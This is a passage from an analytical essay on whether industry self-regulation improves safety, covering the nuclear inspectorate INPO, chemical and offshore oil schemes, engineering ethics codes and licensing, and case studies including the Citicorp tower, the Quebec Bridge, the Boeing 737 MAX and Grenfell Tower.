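No study has compared Responsible Care with an otherwise identical scheme that punished its members, so it is not certain that penalties would have made members cleaner. The vague targets may have mattered as much, because they gave members nothing specific to meet. But the pollution studies are strong evidence against relying on shame and professional norms alone when precautions are expensive and the harm falls on other people. After more than a decade of meetings, advice and signed reports, members did no measurably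 better on pollution than firms that had not joined. Peer pressure may have reduced accidents, which firms already had more to gain from preventing.

King and Lenox think a scheme like this probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", as in nuclear power, where a federal regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. Certification brought in outside auditors, but they checked management systems and could not punish a plant for high emissions. Its apparent lack of effect is therefore not evidence against audits that measure performance and have consequences.

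Responsible Care did seem to protect the industry's shared reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the scheme existed. Public distrust had threatened the companies more directly than pollution had. Once the scheme reduced that threat, members probably had less reason to agree to penalties they might face themselves.

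## Nuclear power's industry inspectorate after Three Mile Island

When Responsible Care began in 1988, American nuclear utilities already had a much stricter arrangement. Their private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends teams into every plant, grades the plant and reports to the utility's chief executive. The utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, which an earlier warning might have prevented.

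On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

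President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It recommended changes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* cites the political scientist Joseph Rees, who found four main themes in the recommendations: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism.

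The utilities had started planning INPO before the commission reported, with good reason. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, counts 237 reactors ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled in the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, though orders had begun to fall before the accident. Ellis credits Bill Lee of Duke Power with leading the effort and lists an "ultimatum" on membership among the reasons it worked. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, so it never had the boiler inspectors' problem of owners who did not take part.

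### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Members' dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million, which is more than $1 million per American reactor. It has about 375 staff, including engineers and managers on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow about 650 more people for shorter assignments in 2025.

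An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Every second visit is a full review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that utilities set up after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch maintenance work, question managers and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO staff study the operating data that each plant sends every month and look for early signs of decline.

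The team compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules, and gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It presents the results to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting, where it may also raise suspicions it cannot yet prove. INPO then checks whether the plant has fixed the problems.

INPO's grades are kept from the public, but chief executives hear each other's read out at a closed meeting. Claims Journal reported in August 2010 that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory and that executives with poor plants had to explain to their peers what they were doing about them. The chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power stations, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. Unlike the self-assessments in Responsible Care, INPO's grades come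 from people who have spent days inside the plant and know how to run one.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's head can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, but it cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor.

INPO also tries to prevent a repeat of the failure to pass on the 1977 warning. Members must report important events, within six business days if they are urgent. INPO analyses the reports and sends warnings to all members. The two most serious kinds of warning contain recommendations that members must act on, and inspectors check that they have.

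INPO's work comes closest to having the force of law in training. An accrediting board reviews each utility's training programmes every six years. Five members sit on each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive (Gallier, 2026). The NRC accepts accredited programmes as meeting its training rule. If the board withdraws accreditation, the utility must tell the NRC, which can inspect the plant and issue orders.

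### Paying for another company's accident

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation and attributes it to the sense of community that the accident created. The title is his phrase for the utilities' position. A bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and regulators could close or restrict reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong. Chemical companies also worried about their shared reputation after Bhopal, but the utilities depended on theirs more because a chemical firm can make something else, while a utility that has spent billions on a reactor can use it only to generate electricity.

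The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability for a nuclear accident, also links operators financially. Each large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 95 participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16.3 billion, which is the limit on liability. Congress decides whether to provide more.

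Suppose an accident did $2 billion of damage to the public. Insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor operators would split the remaining $1.5 billion at $15.8 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would pay $316 million for an accident it did not cause, so it has reason to care how its competitors run their plants. But the operator at fault would pay the same $15.8 million for each of its own reactors. The rule therefore encourages operators to watch one another but weakens the incentive of the one that can prevent the accident. That operator would still lose its plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

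Price-Anderson payments are unlikely to explain why the utilities founded INPO. In 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, which was within the first layer of cover, so no other utility had to contribute. The utilities were probably motivated more by fear of losing their plants and of much stricter regulation. Shared liability may have helped hold INPO together after Congress raised the maximum to $63 million per reactor in 1988.

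Property insurance gives INPO's grades a more regular financial effect. Utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. Members have authorised INPO to send NEIL its evaluation reports, and the results affect what they pay. NEIL resembles the New England mill owners' companies, the kind of insurer that Trout expects to do most for safety. But INPO's influence through insurance rests partly on a federal rule, because the NRC requires utilities to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site.

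### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Plants became more reliable. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the late 2000s. By the end of 2024 the median plant was available more than 93 per cent of the time. According to industry figures, the median reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in many recent years. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are also close to their lowest recorded levels.

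Automatic shutdowns are a reasonable indicator of safety, because each one means something has gone wrong and puts demands on the safety systems. Availability is a weaker indicator because, although a well-maintained plant breaks down less often, a manager can also keep a plant running by putting off repairs.

No large American power reactor has melted down since 1979. About 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 1,500 reactor-years, or one roughly every 16 years with 95 reactors. Commercial reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the risk had never changed and exactly one meltdown had occurred in the whole period, the chance of it happening that early would still have been about 10 per cent. The accident record is therefore consistent with a large improvement but cannot prove one, and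 the case for improvement rests mainly on the smaller events.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. All the operators joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also ordered changes to control rooms, emergency plans and operator training after Three Mile Island. Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found in 1996 that the risk of unplanned outages fell after the accident, but INPO and the new federal rules arrived together. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model can show that INPO could plausibly have caused the improvement, but its result depends on its builders' assumptions about how INPO affects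 a plant.

The deregulation of electricity markets offers a partial test of INPO's effect because it came later and did not reach every plant. From the late 1990s utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity and so earned more when a plant ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation, together with the consolidation of ownership, raised operating performance by about 10 per cent. In 2014 Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety had suffered at the reactors that changed hands, and some measures improved. These reactors belonged to INPO before and after the sale, so INPO cannot explain the whole rise in availability. But most of the fall in automatic shutdowns came in the 1980s, before deregulation, when the possible causes were INPO, the NRC and the operators' growing experience.

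The best evidence that INPO adds something to federal regulation comes from the regulator's own staff. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a conference session transcript, the agency's senior staff official, Michael King, recalls plants that met every federal requirement while INPO had already noticed their performance slipping. He was speaking beside INPO's head at a friendly public event and gave no count of such cases. Still, an inspector who checks only whether a plant obeys the rules would probably miss some kinds of decline that INPO looks for.

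Other accounts give more credit to outside pressure. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and to tougher federal enforcement after the accident. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had decided what to do about some of them as early as 1978. Some were probably not cheap, and POGO blamed the NRC, but INPO had by then promoted excellence for 17 years without getting its members to finish them.

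Accounts of INPO's recent progress also differ. It wants to halve the number of "consequential" events, which it regards as warnings of worse ones, between 2021 and 2030. Its chapter in the NRC's report, dated January 2025, says this is "proving to be challenging" and describes a rise in automatic shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements could be true if the targets are hard to meet, but outsiders cannot check, because INPO does not publish the underlying data.

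### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977, were repairing cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a large hole in the lid itself. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant, in that condition, had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage within a year.

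The industry knew about this danger because the NRC had warned every operator about boric acid corrosion in 1988. The plant's managers had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid, which would have let workers clean and inspect the lid properly. Davis-Besse therefore failed the precaution test, although the reactor kept producing electricity and would have scored well on availability.

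The hole had probably been growing for at least four years. INPO visits each plant about every two years, so its teams must have been at Davis-Besse while the acid was eating through the steel. The NRC also missed it, even though it had inspectors permanently at the site. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep it running until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had influenced the decision.

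INPO learned from the case. In 2003 it began sending specialist teams to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems, and the next year it published principles for a strong safety culture. But two inspectorates had failed at the same time, and a second inspectorate adds less protection if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If each missed one serious fault in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred, but the figure would be closer to one in ten if they tended to trust the same managers and data. The NRC's oversight programme uses operating data that INPO collects, which saves work but makes the two checks less independent.

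### Secrecy, and the power to close a plant

INPO regards confidentiality as essential. A supervisor will talk more openly about a badly run control room if his words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and members are supposed to keep INPO's documents out of litigation. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against campaigners who wanted to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily. Confidentiality also prevents people living near a plant from finding out its grade, and researchers from testing whether poor grades predict trouble.

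INPO has kept its distance from the NRC. Robert Willard, its head, said in March 2026 that it had not been "very transparent with our regulator 13 years ago", though he thought it had improved a great deal. If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first asks the utility to report the violation. If the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

Throughout INPO's history, the NRC has had the power to close plants. It shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change its management. In early 1988, with the reactors still shut, INPO's president sent the company a scathing assessment of its leadership, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO probably understood the company's problems better than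 the NRC did, but INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

In his talk, Ellis describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". The record supports both points, but it does not show whether INPO would have had much influence over a utility determined to resist it if there had been no regulator to back INPO.

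### An INPO for offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The government then suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, even by companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Oil companies, like nuclear operators, now stood to lose from each other's accidents, and the presidential commission on the spill asked INPO to explain how it worked.

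The commission saw that the federal offshore regulator had too little expertise and money to keep up with the industry. An industry body could borrow the best engineers from the companies and set standards above the legal minimum. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, told reporters that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. In its final report in January 2011, the commission recommended a safety institute run by the industry, but warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade association, was unsuited to host it because the association lobbied for the industry.

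In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | None, and it does not lobby | The oil industry's main lobbying body |
| Members | Every nuclear operator | Companies that choose to join |
| Who checks the sites | Its own staff and engineers from other members | Outside audit firms that it accredits |
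| What they check | How well people run the plant | The company's safety management system |
| Result | A grade from 1 to 5, which other chief executives hear | An audit report, with no grade before peers |
| Link to insurance | Evaluation reports go to the members' own insurer | No comparable insurer |

The federal government requires offshore companies to have a safety management system and to use accredited auditors. The audits are similar in content to Responsible Care's later audits, which had no clear effect on accidents or emissions.

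Ellis thinks nuclear power was unusually easy to organise. Utilities served separate regions and hardly competed, their reactors were very similar, and they had few trade secrets to protect from a visiting engineer. Oil companies compete for drilling sites and guard what they know about them. But they could still have put the new body outside the lobbying association and had it grade rigs, so these differences do not explain all its weaknesses.

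### Fewer federal inspections in 2026

The NRC now cites the industry's record, and INPO's part in it, as a reason to inspect less. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho in April 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has worked for a nuclear utility and for the international operators' body that INPO runs from Atlanta, so he knows the system well but is hardly impartial.

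The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* sets out the main change, which the commissioners approved on 25 March. Together with cuts from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. According to a commissioner's vote published by the NRC, the programme required 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and 2,012 just before the cut. If the 38 per cent applies to the latter figure, about 1,250 hours remain. Engineering teams will visit every three years instead of every year, according to an NRC presentation. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

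Nieh has a reasonable argument for some of this. When he was a utility executive, his company was about to spend nearly $1 million on questions that inspectors had raised without finding any violation, and he thought spending the money on equipment would have done more good. Inspections that create this kind of work can make a plant less safe.

But INPO has also been reducing its oversight. Since 2021 it has matched the size of its shorter visits to a plant's performance, and the basic team is now four people. By January 2026 nearly 70 per cent of stations were in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. Both inspectorates cite the industry's good results, which they helped produce, as a reason to do less. If performance declines, both will have fewer people at the plants to notice.

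In September the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the NRC asked whether it had considered the combined effect of its changes, which include 27 sets of new or revised rules. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked what decline in performance would lead the agency to restore a requirement. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the changes are part of a drive to approve new reactors within 18 months.

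The industry is also gaining companies that did not live through Three Mile Island. In April, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that had joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo said it hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, but that it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. INPO had 11 reactor developers in the programme, had confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five, so most of the leading newcomers were at least in contact with it.

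Some of the hesitation is understandable, because INPO developed around large reactors that utilities had already built, and a start-up with only a design on paper has little for it to inspect. But time is getting shorter. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction since June. The Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot programme, and Place said in January that INPO had not yet settled its role there.

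The start-ups also lack some of the reasons the utilities had to cooperate. They compete for the same investors and customers, and they have designs to protect. An accident at one small reactor could still damage public trust in all the others, but a start-up with one test reactor has far less to lose than a utility with twenty large ones. Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whom to cover and at what price, so they may eventually push the start-ups towards INPO.

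## Professional codes, licences and what disaster inquiries found

INPO inspects companies, but professional codes and licences apply to individual engineers, who may have to act against their employers. Few researchers have measured whether this personal duty makes projects safer, so most of the evidence comes from single cases and from inquiries into disasters.

### The duty to the public

The first rule in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary American body, is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code also requires engineers to serve their employers faithfully and keep their secrets. American codes of the 1910s dealt mostly with loyalty to clients and courtesy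 between engineers, and the rule that safety comes first became standard only in the 1970s.

NSPE's ethics board rules on what engineers should do when these duties conflict, and *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy* reviews several of the board's cases. In one, an engineer inspected the structure of an old apartment building for an owner who wanted to sell it. The owner told him in confidence that the wiring and machinery broke the building codes, and the engineer kept quiet. The board ruled that he should have told the authorities.

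In another case, a city engineer found that a sewage plant could not handle the waste from local food factories. Her superior ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. She told other city officials anyway and lost responsibility for the sewage system. The board held that she still had a duty to report the danger to the proper authorities.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) can expel a member, but it can't pay a dismissed engineer's salary or stop a project. Under state law, a licensing board can impose a stronger penalty by taking away an engineer's right to practise. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. Licensing is therefore a form of external regulation, even though engineers usually sit on the boards. In one of its opinions, NSPE says engineers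 have a duty to protect the public partly because the state grants their licences.

### Licences, and the engineers who don't need one

Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907 because people with no engineering background were filing plans with applications for state permits. ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* records that the state engineer who had promoted the law soon noticed a change in the plans he received. He was not a neutral judge of the law, and better plans do not prove that it made anyone safer.

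Louisiana, Florida and Illinois passed licensing laws next. Disasters led some other states to do the same. California began licensing civil engineers in 1929, the year after the St. Francis Dam failed and killed more than 400 people. Texas passed its law in 1937, within weeks of a gas explosion that killed nearly 300 people at a school in New London. By 1950 every state had a law. The states gradually agreed on common examinations, one for new graduates and a later one in the engineer's own field, as NSPE's *Professional Regulation* describes.

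Most of these laws exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products or plant. By common estimates, only about one American engineer in five has a licence. Manufacturers argue that the company already answers for its products in court, and often to a regulator too, so licensing each engineer would add cost but little safety. But the exemption covers the engineers who depend most on a single employer. Unlike consultants, who can refuse one client and work for others, they may lose their whole income if they refuse an order.

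The exemption appeared to matter in an accident in Massachusetts in September 2018. A gas company replaced an old main without moving the sensors that controlled the pressure in the new pipes. The sensors registered falling pressure in the abandoned main, so the system sent far too much gas into the new pipes. Fires and explosions broke out across three towns, killing one person and sending more than 20 to hospital. State law did not require a licensed engineer to approve the utility's plans, and none had. Massachusetts ended the exemption for gas work that December, on the advice of federal accident investigators. A licensed engineer might also have missed the sensors, but would have had a personal reason to look for them.

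There is little direct evidence on whether licences prevent accidents. Researchers could in principle compare states, as Chelius did for workers' compensation, but structural failures are rare, and states also changed their building codes in the decades when they adopted licensing. A 2015 White House review of research on licensing across many occupations reported that most studies found no improvement in quality or safety. Few of the studies concerned engineers, and the review warned that quality is hard to measure.

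One experiment suggests that a code of ethics by itself changes little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. The experiment did not test a code backed by penalties, because software developers rarely need a licence and a written dilemma puts nobody's job at risk.

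### The Citicorp tower

The repair of New York's Citicorp tower in 1978 is the profession's favourite example of an engineer doing his duty. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) made it famous. The 59-storey tower stands on four tall columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, and diagonal braces carry the wind load down to them. In June 1978, a year after the building was finished, a student's question led its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to recalculate the effect of winds that strike a corner. He found that these winds increased the load on some braces by 40 per cent.

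LeMessurier had also learned that the builder had joined the braces with bolts instead of stronger welds. The bolts only had to resist the difference between the wind pulling a joint apart and the building's weight pressing it together. If the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40 per cent, to 140, the bolts carry 65, which is 160 per cent more. LeMessurier's team had also left out a standard safety margin by classifying the braces as trusses instead of columns.

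LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would occur about once every 16 years. A 410-ton concrete block near the top reduced swaying, and when it was working the figure was once every 55 years. But the block needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

He thought about keeping quiet, and believed the only other person who understood the full danger would not reveal it. Instead he spoke to the architect's lawyer on 31 July and then to his own liability insurer, whose staff warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. Two days later he told Citicorp, whose leaders agreed almost at once to pay for repairs. City officials heard the full story on 8 August. Welders worked at night for about two months, fixing steel plates over more than 200 joints. In early September a hurricane headed for New York but turned out to sea.

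LeMessurier expected disclosure to bring lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, so a sense of duty probably contributed to his decision to come forward. But staying silent was also risky for him. The tower had a one in 16 chance each year of meeting a storm strong enough to bring it down, or 48 per cent over ten years, and a collapse would have ruined him. His insurer also reduced the cost of coming forward by paying the $2 million that Citicorp accepted in settlement.

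The tenants and neighbours never learned of the danger. Citicorp's press release said that engineers "have assured us that there is no danger", and the city's acting building commissioner supported the story. A newspaper strike then stopped reporters from asking more. Meanwhile, according to Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, officials secretly drew up plans to evacuate 156 city blocks. NSPE's ethics board later considered a case closely based on the tower. It praised the engineer for reporting his mistake and designing the repair, but ruled that both he and the city engineer had acted unethically by agreeing to secrecy. The board accepted that fear of panic was a legitimate concern, but said it did not justify leaving thousands of people in danger without telling them.

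Other engineers also could not learn from the mistake until Morgenstern's article appeared in 1995. A few weeks earlier, LeMessurier had discussed the tower at a professional conference without mentioning the crisis. Two senior members of LeMessurier's firm then disputed parts of his account. Robert McNamara told Kremer that LeMessurier had considered corner winds during the original design and had discussed the change to bolts. In 1996, LeMessurier told an audience that he knew of another tall building likely to collapse, but he would not name it.

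The danger may even have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. *Citicorp Building*, a later commentary, cites computer studies from 2018 and 2019 that found the critical loads come from winds striking a face of the tower. The original wind-tunnel tests had suggested the same. These findings do not prove that the bolts were strong enough, and LeMessurier had to act on what he believed in 1978. But if he had published his calculations, other engineers could have checked them decades earlier.

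### The Quebec Bridge

Theodore Cooper was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America when the Quebec Bridge Company hired him as consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St. Lawrence River. The Phoenix Bridge Company would design and build it. Phoenix had offered to do the initial design for free if it won the contract, according to part one of Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, and Cooper judged its proposal the "best and cheapest".

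Cooper then lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would make it the longest in the world. Phoenix's designer, Peter Szlapka, did not properly recalculate the bridge's weight. By the time Cooper discovered in 1906 that the steel was much heavier than the design assumed, Phoenix had made a large part of it, and he accepted the higher stresses.

Nobody was in a position to overrule Cooper. In 1903 the Canadian government, which was paying for much of the bridge, proposed having another engineer review the plans. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate, and the government backed down. He was in poor health, supervised the work from New York and never visited the site while the steel superstructure was going up.

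In August 1907 some of the main compression members began to bend. Phoenix thought they had been bent before they were installed, but Norman McLure, Cooper's young inspector on the site, was sure they had bent afterwards. One member's bend grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. On 29 August McLure went to New York to show Cooper the measurements, and Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. The men at Quebec were still working when the bridge collapsed that evening, killing 75 of them.

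The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) blamed the collapse on errors of judgment by Cooper and Szlapka. The commissioners thought the problem had been too difficult for the two men, and they ruled out neglect of duty and a lack of common professional knowledge as causes of the errors (findings reprinted in Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*). They also criticised Phoenix's chief engineer, John Deans, for letting work continue when the bridge was obviously in danger, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quebec Bridge Disaster*.

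If the commission was right about Cooper, a stricter code of ethics would not have saved the bridge, because he believed he was doing his duty. A second engineer who recalculated the weight might have saved it. But the commission focused too narrowly on two men, since the bridge company and the government had both agreed to an arrangement in which one man's mistake would go uncorrected. The government took over the project and had a much heavier bridge built. During construction in 1916, its centre span fell into the river and killed 13 more people, so public control did not make the work safe either.

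### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. At Boeing, these employees, known as authorised representatives, are supposed to act for the FAA while the company pays them and manages their careers.

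The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know it existed. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

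After an 18-month investigation that included interviews with people at Boeing and the FAA, Democratic staff of a congressional committee found that Boeing had avoided classifying MCAS as critical to safety. According to Good Morning America, the staff said Boeing wanted less scrutiny from the FAA and less training for pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, a large customer, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

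Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a fault like this within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing did not report the test to the FAA and had no legal duty to do so. The same article reports that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately.

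The committee also obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, who held formal authority from the government. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Many did not feel free to use their authority against their employer. The survey is some of the most direct evidence available on whether engineers feel able to speak up.

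The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's main conclusion, which blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA's head denied that the system was broken. Democrats wrote the report, but Congress passed a reform with bipartisan support that December. The reform requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and forbids them from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

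### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The insulation behind the panels was also combustible.

British builders had to meet legal fire safety requirements, and the local council's inspectors had to approve the work. Designers and inspectors relied on test reports and certificates, mostly from private organisations that the manufacturers paid, and seldom tested materials themselves. The Building Research Establishment, which ran many of the tests, was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997.

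The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had taken advantage of this system. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from about 2005 that they burned far more dangerously when bent into box shapes, as they later were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It hid this from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the product. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall so that it would pass, then didn't mention the boards in its marketing. According to Housebuilder's *Grenfell Tower tragedy result of decades of failure*, the inquiry called the Building Research Establishment "complicit" in how Celotex misled the market.

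The certifiers could have discovered more than they did. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's criticism of the British Board of Agrément for its "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". Certifiers had a reason to be lenient because a manufacturer that disliked a strict one could take its business elsewhere. Boiler insurers faced similar pressure, but they lost money when a boiler exploded, whereas certifiers bore little of the loss if a certificate they sold was wrong.

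Many warnings reached the government, and the inquiry devoted a chapter to those about cladding. Panels of this type burned violently in a 2001 test for the government, but officials did not publish the result. After a fire killed six people in another London tower in 2009, a coroner asked ministers to clarify the fire safety guidance, but they had not done so by 2017. Grenfell residents had also complained about fire safety for years.

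The Grenfell inquiry blamed the government as well as the companies and certifiers. Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports that the inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answering to one minister. The refurbishment had passed through several layers of approval, but each approver tended to assume that another had checked whether the panels would burn.

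### Submersibles before Titan

Deep-sea submersibles had one of the best safety records of any industry that relied heavily on voluntary standards. Classification societies, the private bodies that survey and grade ships, also certify submersibles. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) has certified about 100 since the 1960s. It reviews each submersible's design, checks the materials, watches construction and testing, and inspects the craft for as long as it stays certified. ASME, which wrote the boiler code, publishes a standard for pressure vessels that hold people.

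In 2019 Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, told Smithsonian magazine that commercial submersibles had gone more than 35 years without an injury. He called the industry "obscenely safe" and complained that its rules had held back innovation. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) also credits the established practices with a strong safety record. Neither Rush nor the report gives a count of dives. If an average of 50 certified submersibles had worked throughout those 35 years, their record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one serious accident per 580 submersible-years, or roughly one every 12 years across the fleet.

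Submersible certification was not entirely voluntary. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan require it for submersibles on their registers, and the US Coast Guard inspects tourist submersibles in places such as Hawaii. But no treaty made certification compulsory on the high seas, and nearly all deep-diving operators obtained it anyway. They had good reason to, since their own pilots were on board and one death could drive customers away from every operator. This record is strong evidence that voluntary standards can work in a small industry whose members know one another.

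### How Titan escaped the standards

OceanGate's first submersible, *Antipodes*, had a steel hull and ABS certification. Rush wanted a lighter, cheaper vessel for trips to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,800 metres down, so his company built *Titan* around a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. ABS had never certified a carbon-fibre hull to carry people under water, and another classification society, DNV, considered the material unsuitable for heavy compression.

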